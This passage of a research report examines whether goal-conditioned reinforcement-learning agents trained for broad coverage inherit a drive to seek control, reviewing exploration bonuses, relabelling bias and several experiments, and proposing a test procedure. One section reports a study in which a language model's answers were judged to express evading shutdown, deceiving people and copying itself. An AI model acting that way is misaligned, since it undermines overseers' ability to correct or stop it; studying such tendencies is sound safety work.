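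Forbes and colleagues propose correcting the bonus only where it would change a decision. Their program estimates the task value and the bonus value of each action separately. If an action is worse for the task than the policy's usual behaviour but the bonus would make it look better, the program lowers the bonus until it no longer does. A version that phased in this correction during training scored significantly higher than training with the uncorrected bonus. Forbes and colleagues prove that the correction preserves the best policies for the task if the value estimates are accurate and training settles on a stable policy. When a bonus is still active at the end of training, it therefore makes sense to check for such a correction before concluding that the policy is biased.

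In *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory*, Malegaonkar, Patil and Christensen (2026) tested episodic exploration bonuses on agents that had to discover and remember an invisible path through a grid. They compared five kinds of networks with memory and evaluated each policy without random actions. When the agents received task reward only for completing the path, a bonus called E3B raised the success rate of one network, RetNet, from 16% to 56%. When they also received reward for each step of progress, E3B lowered RetNet's success rate from 75% to 61% and also lowered the rates of three of the other four networks. A bonus given only on the first visit to a place in each episode lowered success rates much less. Whether a leftover bonus hurts performance therefore depends partly on how well the task reward already guides the agent.

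### Seeking novelty and seeking control

Training with a reward for novelty left the policies in these experiments attracted to novelty, which is different from being attracted to states that keep options open. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) calculates the best behaviour under a reward for each, using an imaginary machine with an alarm that might ring one day. At the start, the agent chooses permanently between two modes, inspection and play. Inspection reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then turns the display off. In play, the display stays on and the agent can press buttons to influence the digits it shows.

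A count bonus favours play over a long enough run because the active display produces more varied symbols, and an empowerment reward favours it because the buttons give the agent one bit of control over the display. Someone watching the agent choose couldn't tell which reward it was trained on. But if the display showed random digits whatever the agent pressed, the count bonus would still favour play, while empowerment would be zero in both modes.

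Novelty can draw trained agents towards danger, just as an exploration bonus would draw the imaginary robot into room D. Forbes and colleagues note that agents trained with RND on *Montezuma's Revenge* tend to seek out risky situations, a behaviour known as "dancing with skulls".

After training, the program usually stops calculating the bonus, and a policy that receives only the current state and goal has no record of where it has been. Any remaining attraction must therefore be to particular places that were rarely visited in training, so the robot might go to the same corner on every run, even when it is no longer new. A policy with memory that was trained on an episodic bonus could learn a more general behavior, such as going wherever it hasn't yet been in the current episode. These predictions follow from what each policy can observe, and the experiments above didn't test them.

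At the fork, an attraction to rare places could draw the robot toward either the hub or the one-way door. If the rare places lie beyond the hub, a robot with goal 1 may take the hub and appear to be keeping its options open. If they lie behind the door, a strong enough attraction would send a robot with goal 7 through it, and the robot would lose access to goal 7 as well as its other options.

The goal samplers in Skew-Fit and MEGA give the policy no bonus that could remain after training, so none of this shows that a sampler has the same effect. If a designer combined a sampler with an exploration bonus, the value function for every goal would include the bonus, which could cause the same detours whatever the owner commands. Relabelled records would reinforce this bias if the relabelling code added the bonus back, and dilute it if the code recomputed only the reward for reaching the substitute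 goal.

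## Habits shared across goals and the bias of hindsight relabelling

Because the same network weights serve every goal, a policy could lean towards the hub even if training never rewarded coverage, novelty or open options. At the fork, nine of the ten commands call for the hub, so most updates there make the policy more likely to choose it. Some of that effect carries over to goal 1, even though, as with the theorems about power-seeking, the majority doesn't change the best route for that goal.

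*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) makes a similar argument about future general-purpose AI systems. Ngo and colleagues expect policies to be more likely to learn goals that correlate more consistently with reward. Many real-world tasks require resources, so training could keep reinforcing the goal of acquiring them. On a strict reading of their definition, something is a policy's goal only if the policy pursues it even when doing so isn't useful for anything else, which is close to what this report means by a control-seeking disposition.

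They qualify the claim by noting that a wider range of training tasks would remove many accidental correlations, and that a policy may learn narrow exceptions for the few cases where a correlation fails. Their analysis concerns large models fine-tuned on human feedback, so applying it to a goal-conditioned robot is an extrapolation.

One of their examples shows the mechanism in a small trained agent. The agent earned reward for opening boxes, and each box used up one key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so another key was always useful. When testers provided more keys than boxes, the agent kept collecting keys it had no use for.

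### A toy network at the fork

Suppose a network chooses the hub with probability 1/(1 + e^(−x)), where x = b + c. The term b is shared by all goals, and each goal has its own c. All terms start at zero. In each pass, the robot practises all ten goals once. For each goal, b and that goal's c then move by 0.1 times the error, up if the hub was the right choice and down if the door was.

After one pass, the nine hub goals have raised b by more than goal 1 has lowered its own term, and the robot with goal 1 chooses the hub 59% of the time. This rises to 72% after eight passes. By then the robot makes few mistakes on the nine hub goals, so they hardly change b any more, but its errors on goal 1 are still large. After about 34 passes, the robot with goal 1 chooses the door more often than the hub.

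An eleventh goal, behind the door and never practised, has no term of its own. Given this goal at the same point in training, the robot would go to the hub 89% of the time. More practice on the first ten goals wouldn't fix this, because b stays positive.

If the argument is right, the robot's errors towards the hub should be largest for goals it has rarely or never practised, or can't tell apart from others, and should shrink as it practises the goal. A real network usually receives goals as coordinates or images, so what the robot learned about goal 1 may help with an unpractised goal close to it, but probably won't help with one that looks more like goal 7.

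The network learns to favour whichever choice most of its practice goals require, whether or not that choice leads somewhere open. If most of those goals lay behind the one-way door, it would learn to go through the door too often. At the fork, this habit resembles control-seeking only because the hub is both the choice most goals require and the open one. The two will often coincide, since a place with many exits lies on the way to many goals.

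### When nothing corrects the habit

Practice on any goal for which the hub is the wrong choice provides a correction. For goal 1, the robot gets 0.729 through the door and 0.590 through the hub, so a learner that compares the two should lower its estimate of the hub for that goal. This is a good reply for goals the robot has practised extensively, but the correction can be missing or weak for several reasons.

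The training goals may never include a case where the habit hurts performance, as with the keys. The robot may also never try the door when its goal is 1, so its estimate of the door's value is extrapolated from other goals. Or the network may compress goal images so heavily that goal 1 looks the same as a goal beyond the hub. Even if none of this applies, the loss in value may be too small to detect. With γ = 0.99, the door is worth 0.970 and the hub 0.951, and errors in a neural network's estimates can easily exceed that difference.

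A goal sampler can strengthen or weaken the correction without changing any reward. If half of all practice in the toy example were on goal 1, the first updates to the shared term would cancel out, and after one pass the robot with goal 1 would choose the hub 44% of the time instead of 59%. A sampler that favours rare goals would have this effect if goal 1 were rare.

But goal 1 is only three steps away, so an exploring robot may soon reach it often. MEGA, which commands the least-visited goals within reach, would then seldom command goal 1 and would have the robot practise distant goals instead. If nearly all of those lie beyond the hub, this practice may strengthen a general habit of setting off on long trips through it. These are predictions from how the updates work, and no published experiment appears to have compared samplers on this point.

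### Learning only from what worked

Some methods do without a value function and learn by imitation. Goal-conditioned supervised learning treats every episode as a demonstration of how to reach the state where it ended, and trains the network to repeat the recorded actions when given that state as its goal. Upside-down reinforcement learning is a broader version in which the command can also specify a time or an amount of reward. Srivastava, Shyam and colleagues (2019) found in *Training Agents using Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* that it was surprisingly competitive with traditional algorithms on some tasks.

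Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) show in *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* that these methods contain a shared habit in exact form. Leaving out the time limit, their formula for each round of training is

π_new(a|s,g) ∝ π_avg(a|s) · P(g|s,a).

Here π_avg is the robot's average behaviour over all goals, and P(g|s,a) is how often action a in state s led to g, whatever goal the robot had at the time. The new policy for every goal starts from the same π_avg, so the policies can differ only through P(g|s,a).

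In a deterministic environment, that factor separates them well. Suppose the robot at the fork begins by choosing routes and passages at random. Half of its trips go through the door to goal 1 and a twentieth reach goal 1 through the hub, so after one round it takes the door 91% of the time when given goal 1. It stays at 91% in later rounds because both routes count as successes and the method doesn't reward speed.

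Randomness changes this. Suppose the fork is a single step with two outcomes, the hub side and the door side, and the robot slips to the wrong side 20% of the time. Nine in ten commands are for the hub side. The best policy always steers for the requested side and succeeds 80% of the time.

If we start from that policy and apply the formula, the robot told to go to the door side steers for the hub 69% of the time after one round, 81% after two, and eventually every time. It steers for the hub so often that most of its arrivals on the door side are accidents, and the program stores each accident as a demonstration of how to get there.

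How often each side is commanded greatly affects the error. If a sampler commanded both sides equally often, the robot would steer for the wrong side only 20% of the time in the long run. Reducing slips to 1% while keeping the original commands also helps, bringing the long-run error on door commands to about 9%. This pattern fits a later proof in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, 2025) that the policies and their success rates change continuously as a deterministic environment becomes slightly random.

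Štrupl and colleagues demonstrate the failure with two equally common goals and two actions, each of which produces the matching outcome 60% of the time. Even if training starts from the best policy, after one round the robot chooses the wrong action 40% of the time, and its success rate falls from 60% to 52%. More data doesn't help, because the update causes the error. The researchers acknowledge that practical versions still produce useful policies, and consider it an open question when this happens.

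*Autonomous Learning From Success and Failure* (2025) points out that when an episode misses its goal, supervised learning only reinterprets it as a success at something else and never counts the miss as evidence against the actions. Its proposed method adds that negative feedback. Skew-Fit and MEGA learn values and keep some records of failure, so the collapse described above doesn't directly apply to them. But relabelling can distort values too, in a way that makes the robot less likely to keep its options open.

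### How relabelling counts luck

Suppose the robot has goal g and can take a one-step gamble that reaches g 20% of the time and otherwise traps it permanently. The program keeps the original record of each attempt and adds four copies in which the goal is relabelled as the state the robot reached. An attempt that reaches g therefore produces five successful records for g. An attempt that fails produces one failed record for g and four records for the trap, which don't lower the program's estimate of the gamble's value for g.

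| Records for goal g from 100 gambles | Original | Relabelled | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Failures | 80 | 0 | 80 |

The true success rate is 20%, but the rate in the stored data is 100/180, or about 56%. With a true rate p and k copies, the stored rate is p(1 + k)/(1 + kp). With γ = 0.9, the gamble is worth 0.18 but appears to be worth 0.50. If the robot also has a safe route to g that takes 7 to 16 steps, it would wrongly reject that route.

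The same error appears at the fork when there may be a pit behind the door. With accurate estimates, the robot with goal 1 should switch to the hub once the risk of a pit exceeds 19%. Suppose the robot uses the door only for goal 1, and the program relabels with the final state of each episode, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did by default. With four relabelled copies, the robot would keep using the door until the risk exceeded 54%, so it would give up its other options and risk its own goal far too readily.

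A sampler that spreads commands over many goals could worsen the robot's overconfidence about a risky action, if the robot tries that action while pursuing other goals. In the table, the robot was pursuing g in all 100 gambles. If it had been pursuing g in only 10 of them, the original records would contain 2 successes and 8 failures for g, but relabelling would still add 80 successes. The apparent success rate would then be 82/90, or 91%.

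In *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove that relabelling causes this kind of overestimate, using the example of an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there permanently. The agent learns to choose this action every time. Suppose there are 100 possible states and the agent tries the action equally often under every goal. The action reaches any particular goal 1% of the time, but with four relabelled copies per attempt, it appears to succeed about 80% of the time. By choosing it, the agent gives up all its options, which is the opposite of seeking control.

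They also prove that relabelling is unbiased in deterministic environments where the agent can reach every goal from every starting state. The one-way door violates the second condition. But this particular bias still can't arise at the original fork without the pit, because each action there always has the same result, so there are no lucky outcomes to overcount.

### Running red lights

*USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls the problem a survivorship bias and tests its effect on trained policies. In a small grid, the direct path to the goal crossed an area with a 75% chance of stopping the robot. An agent trained with relabelling took that path, while ordinary Q-learning found the longer, safe one. Because the grid was small enough to store a separate value for every case, the researchers could confirm that relabelling had inflated the value of the risky path.

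The bias also appeared with neural networks. A simulated car trained with ordinary relabelling learned to run a red light, while one trained with USHER, the researchers' correction, waited. A mobile robot that threw a ball in uncertain wind hit its target 55% of the time with ordinary relabelling and 75% with USHER. In another task, a wheeled robot could take a short route that was sometimes blocked. In simulation, when the route was blocked, ordinary relabelling succeeded about half the time and USHER nearly always. On the physical robot, ordinary relabelling succeeded 4 times out of 10 and USHER 6, but that is too few attempts to draw a firm conclusion.

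On deterministic tasks with a robot arm, the two methods performed about equally, as the theory predicts. I find the results more convincing together than individually, because the gap between the methods appears only where chance matters. But none of the experiments measured how many other goals remained reachable. They show that relabelling can make a policy accept too much risk, which leads to a loss of options when the consequences are irreversible.

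Relabelling remains common. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to train robot policies that follow written instructions, relabelling failed attempts with the tasks they accomplished. *Improving Language Agents through BREW* (2025) applies it to language agents, which raises the proportion of successful examples from a half to about two thirds. Its system runs the relabelled task again, and a different result could in principle reveal that the first success was luck, which changing the label alone can't do.

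### Corrections and overcorrections

USHER weights each record to compensate for how much the outcome affected the choice of goal. In the 20% gamble, g appears on all five records of a successful attempt and on one of the five records of a failed attempt. Averaged over all attempts, g appears on 36% of records. Dividing this average by the share for each outcome gives a weight of 0.36/1 = 0.36 for a success and 0.36/0.2 = 1.8 for a failure. The 100 successes then count as 36 and the 80 failures as 144, which restores the true success rate of 20%.

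In practice, USHER has to learn these probabilities with a neural network, and extreme weights make training unstable. Schramm and colleagues therefore limit the weights, and report the best performance when they stay between roughly 0.77 and 1.3. In this example, those limits would leave the apparent success rate at about 43%. Someone judging a system should check whether it uses a correction and, if so, what limits it puts on the weights.

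An earlier correction assumed that the goal on a record gives no information about the next state once the previous state and action are known. Schramm and colleagues argue that this is wrong for relabelled data, because the program picks the goal from what happened afterwards. In the gamble, a relabelled record for g exists only if the robot was lucky. A simpler safeguard is to relabel some records with goals drawn uniformly at random, a variant that *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* (2026) describes. These goals don't depend on the outcome, so they add failures as well as successes.

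The difficulty also affects agents that learn entirely from recorded data. *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Bae, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that commit to a route because a few recorded trips along it happened to succeed. One of its tests is a maze whose teleporters send the agent to one of three exits at random, some of which can leave it unable to reach its goal.

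Relabelling isn't the only possible cause in these agents. Many learn values with a rule that can give more weight to better-than-expected outcomes. If such outcomes get 70% of the weight, a 20% chance of success looks like 37%, even when the data contain successes and failures in the right proportions. When an agent takes irreversible risks, the value update is therefore worth checking as well as the relabelling code.

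Bae and colleagues address this with a planner that finds where recorded trips diverge and checks where each branch leads. If any known branch leads to a place from which the goal can't be reached, the planner heavily penalizes the route or removes it. They report large gains in mazes with a lot of randomness. On one ordinary large maze, the method scored 90%, compared with 91% for the learner it builds on.

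Taken literally, this rule is too cautious for an agent that maximises expected return. If the door at the fork had a 1% chance of leading to a pit, it would still be worth 0.722 to a robot with goal 1, compared with 0.590 for the hub, but the planner would rule out the door and send the robot through the hub. This behaviour comes from the planner's safety rule and would disappear if the pit were filled in, but an observer could easily mistake it for a learned preference for keeping options open.

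## What trained agents did when given one goal

Several groups have trained agents on many tasks, or in ways that led to wide exploration, and recorded what the agents did when given a single goal. These studies were not designed to test for control-seeking. None of the experiments described below measured whether an agent gave up return on its goal to keep other states within reach, and none used a goal sampler that maximises entropy. They are therefore indirect evidence about whether trained agents develop a drive for control, and they mainly show which kinds of behaviour can have other causes.

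### Broad training in XLand

Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, trained goal-conditioned agents on a very wide range of goals in XLand, a simulated 3D world of ramps, raised floors and movable objects. Each goal combines simple conditions, such as holding a purple sphere or being near a yellow pyramid, and may offer several alternative ways to meet it. An episode lasts 900 steps, and the agent gets a reward of 1 on each step when the goal holds and 0 otherwise. The agent's network has a memory and receives a camera image, a reading of the forces on any object it holds, and the goal, which stays the same for the whole episode.

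XLand selected practice tasks of moderate difficulty, whereas Skew-Fit and MEGA favor rare states or goals. It generated varied tasks and kept one only if the agent rarely scored high on it, the agent usually beat a random policy, and the random policy scored poorly. These checks don't measure how rare a state or goal is, so XLand could keep choosing similar tasks. It is therefore evidence about broad training, which may have different effects from an incentive for coverage.

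Early training did include an objective that encouraged exploration. Stooke and colleagues trained five generations of agents, and each generation after the first learned partly by imitating the best agent of the one before. The first two generations used "self reward-play". After an agent achieved its goal, it was rewarded for undoing it, then for achieving it again, without a reset. Like other practice without resets, this could have rewarded keeping options open, but the training program removed that incentive by not counting rewards after a switch toward the value of earlier actions. The last three generations trained on the ordinary reward. They could still have picked up habits from the first two through imitation, and no experiment tested for this.

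### The chasm

In one set of hand-made tests, agents had to build a ramp to get near an object on the far side of a chasm. They fell into the chasm, which was impossible to escape, and never earned any reward. Stooke and colleagues point out that training contained no inescapable regions, and infer that the agents assume they can't get trapped.

An agent that fell into the chasm could no longer reach the object or pursue its other options. A policy that recognised the danger should therefore have stayed out, whether it pursued only the object or had a general tendency to keep its options open. The agents' mistake is evidence about what they had learned to recognise, but it is little evidence about which they would favour if the goal and the options conflicted.

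It does suggest that broad training doesn't necessarily teach a policy to recognise a kind of irreversible step that wasn't in its training. Mistakes in XLand were easy to recover from. Even when a player used a gadget to remove an object or another player from the world, the program put it back after three seconds. Hindsight relabelling can bias agents towards accepting too much risk, but this is an unlikely explanation here because the training procedure that Stooke and colleagues describe doesn't relabel goals.

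### Throwing things about

In another test, a purple pyramid sat on a raised floor with no ramp up to it, a situation that never occurred in training. The agent first moved around as if looking for a ramp, then started throwing objects. After about five seconds, a slab landed with one end on the upper floor. The agent froze it in place with a gadget, walked up it and reached the pyramid.

Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown the objects to look for a ramp hidden under them, or that it may have had a habit of increasing the entropy of its surroundings when it didn't know what to do. The second interpretation resembles a drive for coverage, but it rests on one episode that the researchers selected as interesting, and they didn't measure the entropy. The agent also lost nothing by throwing objects, since it knew no way up, and it went to the pyramid once it had a way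 up. This behavior fits exploration in pursuit of the goal better than a disposition to seek control.

In a related case, continuing to move things would have reduced the agent's return. The agent had to put a black cube and a yellow cube near a purple one while keeping the black and yellow cubes apart. It rearranged them repeatedly until, after about 50 seconds, they satisfied the goal. The agent doesn't observe its reward, so it had to judge this from what it saw. It then stopped moving the cubes. An agent with a strong habit of creating variety would have kept moving them, although this too is a single episode.

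Stooke and colleagues could also tell from the network's internal activity whether the goal currently held. When a goal had several alternatives, however, they could not recover the state of every condition, including conditions that mattered only for alternatives the agent wasn't pursuing. A policy that deliberately kept those alternatives within reach would presumably need to track those conditions. This evidence is weak because the method grouped similar patterns of activity and could have missed finer detail. The network also estimated a value for each alternative, and the agent could switch between alternatives to satisfy the goal it was given. In one episode, it was carrying a pyramid towards an orange floor when it saw a yellow sphere, and it switched to putting the pyramid beside the sphere, which also satisfied the goal.

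### Changing the goal midway

The XLand result that looks most like evidence of option-keeping comes from a test in which the goal changed during an episode, which never happened in training. Stooke and colleagues chose 500 tasks with single-condition goals and had the other players stand still. They ran each episode for 1,350 steps instead of 900 and replaced the goal a third of the way through. The agent and one whose memory they had reset when the goal changed performed almost equally well on the new goal.

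The comparison doesn't show whether the agents had kept themselves ready for other goals, because the reset changed only the agent's memory and left the agent and the objects where they were. Suppose the robot at the fork goes through the one-way door to goal 1, and the owner then names goal 7. The robot will fail whether or not someone resets its memory. If it had waited at the hub, it could succeed in both cases. Its performance would be the same with and without the reset, whether it had given up its options or kept them.

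The result shows that memories from the first goal did little harm to performance on the second. Because the researchers ignored performance on the first goal, they can't tell from this result that the agents gave up anything to stay flexible. Agents in XLand could also undo most of what they did, so many goals would have stayed reachable even if the agents made no effort to keep them reachable.

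### A habit that brought no clear reward

One XLand experiment measured a general habit that varied training had produced. Stooke and colleagues saved 13 versions of the final-generation agent during training and had them play every pairing in 1,000 worlds. In one game, an agent could put either of two spheres on its target floor, while the other player's goal was to put one of those spheres on a different floor. Later versions more often chose the sphere that avoided a conflict, although this didn't necessarily increase their average return. The saved versions had never trained against each other, so the habit must have come from other tasks.

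The agents' habit of choosing the uncontested sphere makes it more plausible that broad training could also produce a habit of keeping options open. But the two spheres were equally far from the target floor, so choosing the uncontested one required no extra travel. Avoiding conflict may also have helped against strong players, since early versions of the agents without the habit scored less as their opponents became better trained. The game therefore didn't test whether the habit would persist if it clearly lowered the agents' return.

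### Wide exploration with one goal

A robot given a single goal can roam widely even without a coverage objective, so roaming alone doesn't show that it inherited a drive for coverage from its goal sampler. In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a learning agent the same target state in every training episode, with no rewards, demonstrations or easier goals.

Three of the tasks used a simulated robot arm, which had to put a lid on a box, move a block between bins or insert a peg into a hole. The fourth was a spiral maze. A policy that acted at random failed in all 600,000 episodes of each arm task. The trained agents first succeeded after an average of about 3,200 episodes with the box, 9,300 with the bins and 15,900 with the peg.

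Before these successes, the agents learned to move the arm, then push objects, and finally pick them up. They also did things with no obvious connection to the goal, such as flipping the lid or pushing the block far away. As the success rate rose, they moved the object to new positions less often. Some of this decline would have happened anyway, because fewer positions remained unvisited. But the decline came earlier in the box and peg tasks than in the bin task, which the agents took longer to learn.

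Liu and colleagues used a single target goal to collect data but still trained the policy on many sampled goals. Training it only on the target made performance worse. The policy's objective also included a bonus for varied actions, but this bonus alone can't explain the exploration. Soft actor-critic, which uses a similar bonus, rarely reached the target even with a dense reward.

### How the goal's representation drives exploration

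*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this behaviour to how the method represents states. The method learns a list of numbers ψ(s) for each state and a list φ(s,a) for each state-action pair. Training makes φ(s,a) more similar to the representations of states that followed that action and less similar to those of unrelated states. The policy then favours actions for which φ(s,a) is similar to the goal's representation, ψ(g).

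Suppose that φ(s,a) equals the average representation of the states that follow, with nearer states counting for more. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that the policy then maximises the expected value of

Σ γ^t · ψ(s_t)·ψ(g).

The product ψ(s_t)·ψ(g) measures how similar the state at step t is to the goal in the agent's representation. The agent therefore behaves as if it were rewarded for visiting states that resemble the goal, although it receives no such reward.

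At first, the agent hasn't learned to distinguish between states, so all of them resemble the goal. Suppose every representation has length 1, and a visited state's representation consists of c times the goal's plus a part of its own. Two unrelated states then have a similarity of c², while a state and its future can have a similarity of 1. Training favors a larger difference between these similarities, 1 − c², which is 0.19 when c = 0.9 and reaches its maximum of 1 when c = 0. This removes the visited states' resemblance to the goal, and the policy moves on to unvisited states that still have it. Bastankhah and colleagues prove that c falls to zero in a simplified case where the agent hasn't found the goal and the goal's representation stays fixed.

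Once the agent reaches the goal, the goal becomes part of the recorded future of the states that led to it. Training makes those states more similar to the goal, so the policy returns by the same path. The agent switches from exploring to pursuing the goal without a schedule or a separate exploration reward.

### Without a neural network

To test whether this depended on a neural network, Bastankhah and colleagues built a version that stored 16 numbers for each state in a table, and gave it the true effect of each action. In the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between three pegs, the more an agent visited a state before first reaching the goal, the less that state resembled the goal. After the agent reached the goal, this relationship reversed.

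They then replaced the lists with a separate similarity score for every pair of state and goal. The agent needed about 100 times as much experience to find the goal and ended with a low success rate. Efficient exploration therefore depended on compact representations shared across comparisons between states, and did not require a neural network.

The researchers also changed the agent's representation of a four-room maze directly, so that a patch of one room looked identical to the goal. The agent often detoured into the patch, even when it went on to reach the real goal. In another test, they moved agents closer to the goal at various points in training. The agents went to the nearest region that resembled the goal, even when the path to the goal itself was shorter.

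These detours matter for judging a trained robot because they were systematic and made the route longer, even though no part of training had rewarded coverage. At the fork, a robot with goal 1 might take the hub because the hub resembles goal 1 in its representation. Or it might keep using the hub because that route first led it to goal 1, without having any general tendency to preserve options. Liu and colleagues saw something similar in the bin task, where one training run produced an agent that flicked the block across and another produced one that lifted it.

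### When the goal is impossible

Liu and colleagues also gave the agent an unreachable goal in a maze. The agent seemed to head towards it, then got stuck and left a fair number of states unexplored. Bastankhah and colleagues ran a similar test with their tabular version, using as the goal a random list of numbers that matched no place in the maze. The agent eventually covered the entire maze, and once no state resembled the goal any longer, it wandered at random indefinitely.

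The different outcomes may come from how the two versions generalise. A neural network applies what it learns about one place to similar places, so locations near an impossible goal might keep looking promising, whereas the table stores each state separately. The difference in goals may also matter, as one was a location the agent couldn't enter and the other was a meaningless list of numbers. Neither experiment separated these explanations.

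A policy with an unreachable or unfamiliar goal may therefore roam without having inherited a drive for coverage. The agents in these experiments moved on to new areas because training kept changing their representations. Freezing the network before a test stops those changes, and the policy may then keep returning to one misleading place, as it might with a leftover exploration bonus. If no action looks better than another, it may wander. Either behavior could occur in a policy that had never trained with a coverage sampler.

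### More goals didn't always mean more exploration

Both groups compared data from one goal with data from many. Liu and colleagues found that agents that collected data with only the hard goal succeeded more often than agents that trained on easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. When the researchers moved objects unexpectedly during tests, the single-goal agents did better in three of the four conditions. The researchers attribute this to the wider range of states those agents had seen. The number of goals in training is therefore a poor measure of how broad an agent's experience is.

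In the tabular version, Bastankhah and colleagues compared the single imaginary goal with a new random goal for each episode. Random goals led to more diverse behaviour, but visited states kept their misleading resemblance, and the agent often became trapped in small areas. This is close to a comparison between training regimes, but the random goals didn't favour rarely reached states, whereas a coverage sampler would. The experiment also examined exploration during training, not whether a finished policy would give up return.

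Bastankhah and colleagues also compared their single-goal agent with one that received a novelty bonus from random network distillation. They added a third dimension to a maze. The agents could move freely along it, but doing so didn't help them reach the goal. During training, the agent with the bonus visited about 65% of the maze's 1,331 cells, compared with 40% for the single-goal agent. The start and goal were both in the same layer of 121 cells, so even the single-goal agent visited more than 400 cells outside that layer. An agent can therefore explore irrelevant parts of its environment extensively without a novelty bonus, though the bonus increased this exploration here.

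In another version, one room contained a reading that changed at random. The agent with the bonus spent two to four times as much of each episode there, and kept doing so after it had found the goal. This agrees with the earlier evidence that exploration bonuses can distract a policy from its task.

### Instrumental behaviour in a language model

Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, tested a different kind of agent, the language model OLMo-3-7B-Think. They used 16 of the saved versions that its developers released from several stages of training. The model learned first from example answers, then from preferences between answers, and finally by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

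The researchers gave each version the same 76 written scenarios. Another language model, GPT-4o, judged whether the responses expressed behaviour such as evading shutdown, deceiving people or making copies of the model.

| Version of the model | Responses judged instrumental | Number out of 76 |
|---|---|---|
| After training on examples | 25.0% | 19 |
| After preference training, just before reinforcement learning | 38.2% | 29 |
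| Step 200 of reinforcement learning | 46.1% | 35 |
| Step 800 | 22.4% | 17 |
| Final version | 11.8% | 9 |

Most of the rise from 25.0% to 46.1% happened before reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning added only six scenarios by step 200, and the uncertainty ranges before it and at step 200 overlap widely. A second judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, agreed with GPT-4o on only 55% of the responses at the peak, compared with 88% for the final version. The later decline is clearer, and a larger model from the same family also had a lower rate after reinforcement learning (22.4%) than after training on examples (35.5%).

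The scenarios often encourage the behaviour they test for. In one, the model is in charge of a climate conference that sceptics might disrupt, and is asked to include steps that people may not immediately notice. In another, the model is asked for a progress report after a team member falls ill, and is warned that the boss may replace it if the project looks likely to fail. The judge rated the model's written responses, and the model didn't have to give up success on a task to preserve its options, as a control-seeking robot would. The researchers limited each response to 1,024 tokens, which may have cut off some reasoning before the model reached an answer.

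The study provides very little evidence about goal samplers, because it compared stages of training in one family of models and did not vary the coverage of their practice goals. Its results are a reason to check saved versions from partway through training, since comparing only the first and last would have missed the temporary rise.

### The missing direct comparison

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have compared policies trained for broad coverage with other policies on a fixed goal where keeping options open reduces return. This conclusion is tentative because a relevant measurement could be in a paper on exploration, robustness or transfer that never mentions control-seeking. The closest measurements are still of exploration bonuses, which are part of the policy's own reward.

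*Information-Theoretic Policy Pre-Training with Empowerment* (2025) comes close to testing whether broadly trained agents seek control when given a single goal. It trains agents with an empowerment objective and then fine-tunes them to reach goals in a grid. For two of its algorithms, the researchers fine-tuned the policies separately on every possible goal state, which took 835 runs per algorithm. They used these runs to measure how much the pre-training helped. If pre-training also left an attraction to open positions, it might show up in the runs as unnecessary detours on the way to goals in dead ends.

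*Measuring Empowerment from Offline Data for Intrinsically Motivated Exploration* (2026) trains goal-conditioned agents with bonuses for empowerment and novelty. Both bonuses shrink steadily and reach zero halfway through training, which the researchers found worked better than keeping them constant. They evaluated the agents on goals spread across mazes and on moving a ball or a cube. These agents would be useful for testing whether an attraction to empowerment survives long after the reward for it has ended. A positive result wouldn't carry over to goal samplers, though, because this design, like exploration bonuses, trains the policy itself on empowerment.

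## How to test a trained policy for inherited control-seeking

To show that a policy has inherited a drive for control, a tester has to show that the policy gives up return on its current goal to keep or gain reachable states, and that training for broad coverage caused this. The procedure below is a proposal. No one appears to have published a study using all of it, but Mark and colleagues used the retraining step to study exploration bonuses.

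### Forks with a known price

The tester first builds a family of forks like the two-route example. The route through the hub always takes five steps and leaves all ten goals reachable. The route through the one-way door leads only to goal 1, and its length varies. With goal 1, a reward of 1 on arrival and γ = 0.9, this sets the price of choosing the hub:

| Steps through the door | Value of the door | Value of the hub | Return lost by taking the hub |
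|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.590 | 0.590 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.066 |
| 3 | 0.729 | 0.590 | 0.139 |
| 2 | 0.810 | 0.590 | 0.220 |
| 1 | 0.900 | 0.590 | 0.310 |

The main result for each policy is the largest loss in discounted return at which it still takes the hub more than half the time. A policy that takes the hub when the door route has four steps, but not when it has three, behaves as if the hub were worth an extra 0.066 to 0.139. Longer routes allow finer measurements. With γ = 0.99 and a hub route of 50 steps, taking the hub instead of a 49-step door route loses only 0.006.

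The hub should offer everything the door offers and more. Tarsney proved that no ranking of options by power can be complete, so if one route led to three rooms and the other to four different rooms, the tester might be unable to tell which choice was control-seeking.

Some tests should offer a chance to gain options as well as keep them. Dmitri Gallow, whose formal work Thorstad discusses, argues that a bias towards preserving options isn't a bias towards making them as likely as possible to remain. A policy could therefore avoid losing options without trying to gain more. To test whether it tries to gain more, the tester can put a key two steps off the direct path to goal 1. The key should open nine rooms that have nothing to do with that goal.

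Before any of this, the tester has to check that the policy has learned to choose the right route at the fork. With the hub blocked, a robot sent to goal 1 should use the door. With both routes open, a robot sent to goal 7 should avoid the door. If it fails the second check, it may not have learned that going through the door gives anything up, much as the XLand agents didn't recognise that they couldn't climb out of the chasm.

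### Which mistakes count

The hub is the best route for nine of the ten goals, so a raw count of visits to it would mostly measure competence. The tester needs the best policy for each goal as a baseline. In a small simulator, value iteration finds it by repeating the update

V(s,g) ← max over a of γ·Σ P(s′|s,a)·[r(s′,g) + V(s′,g)]

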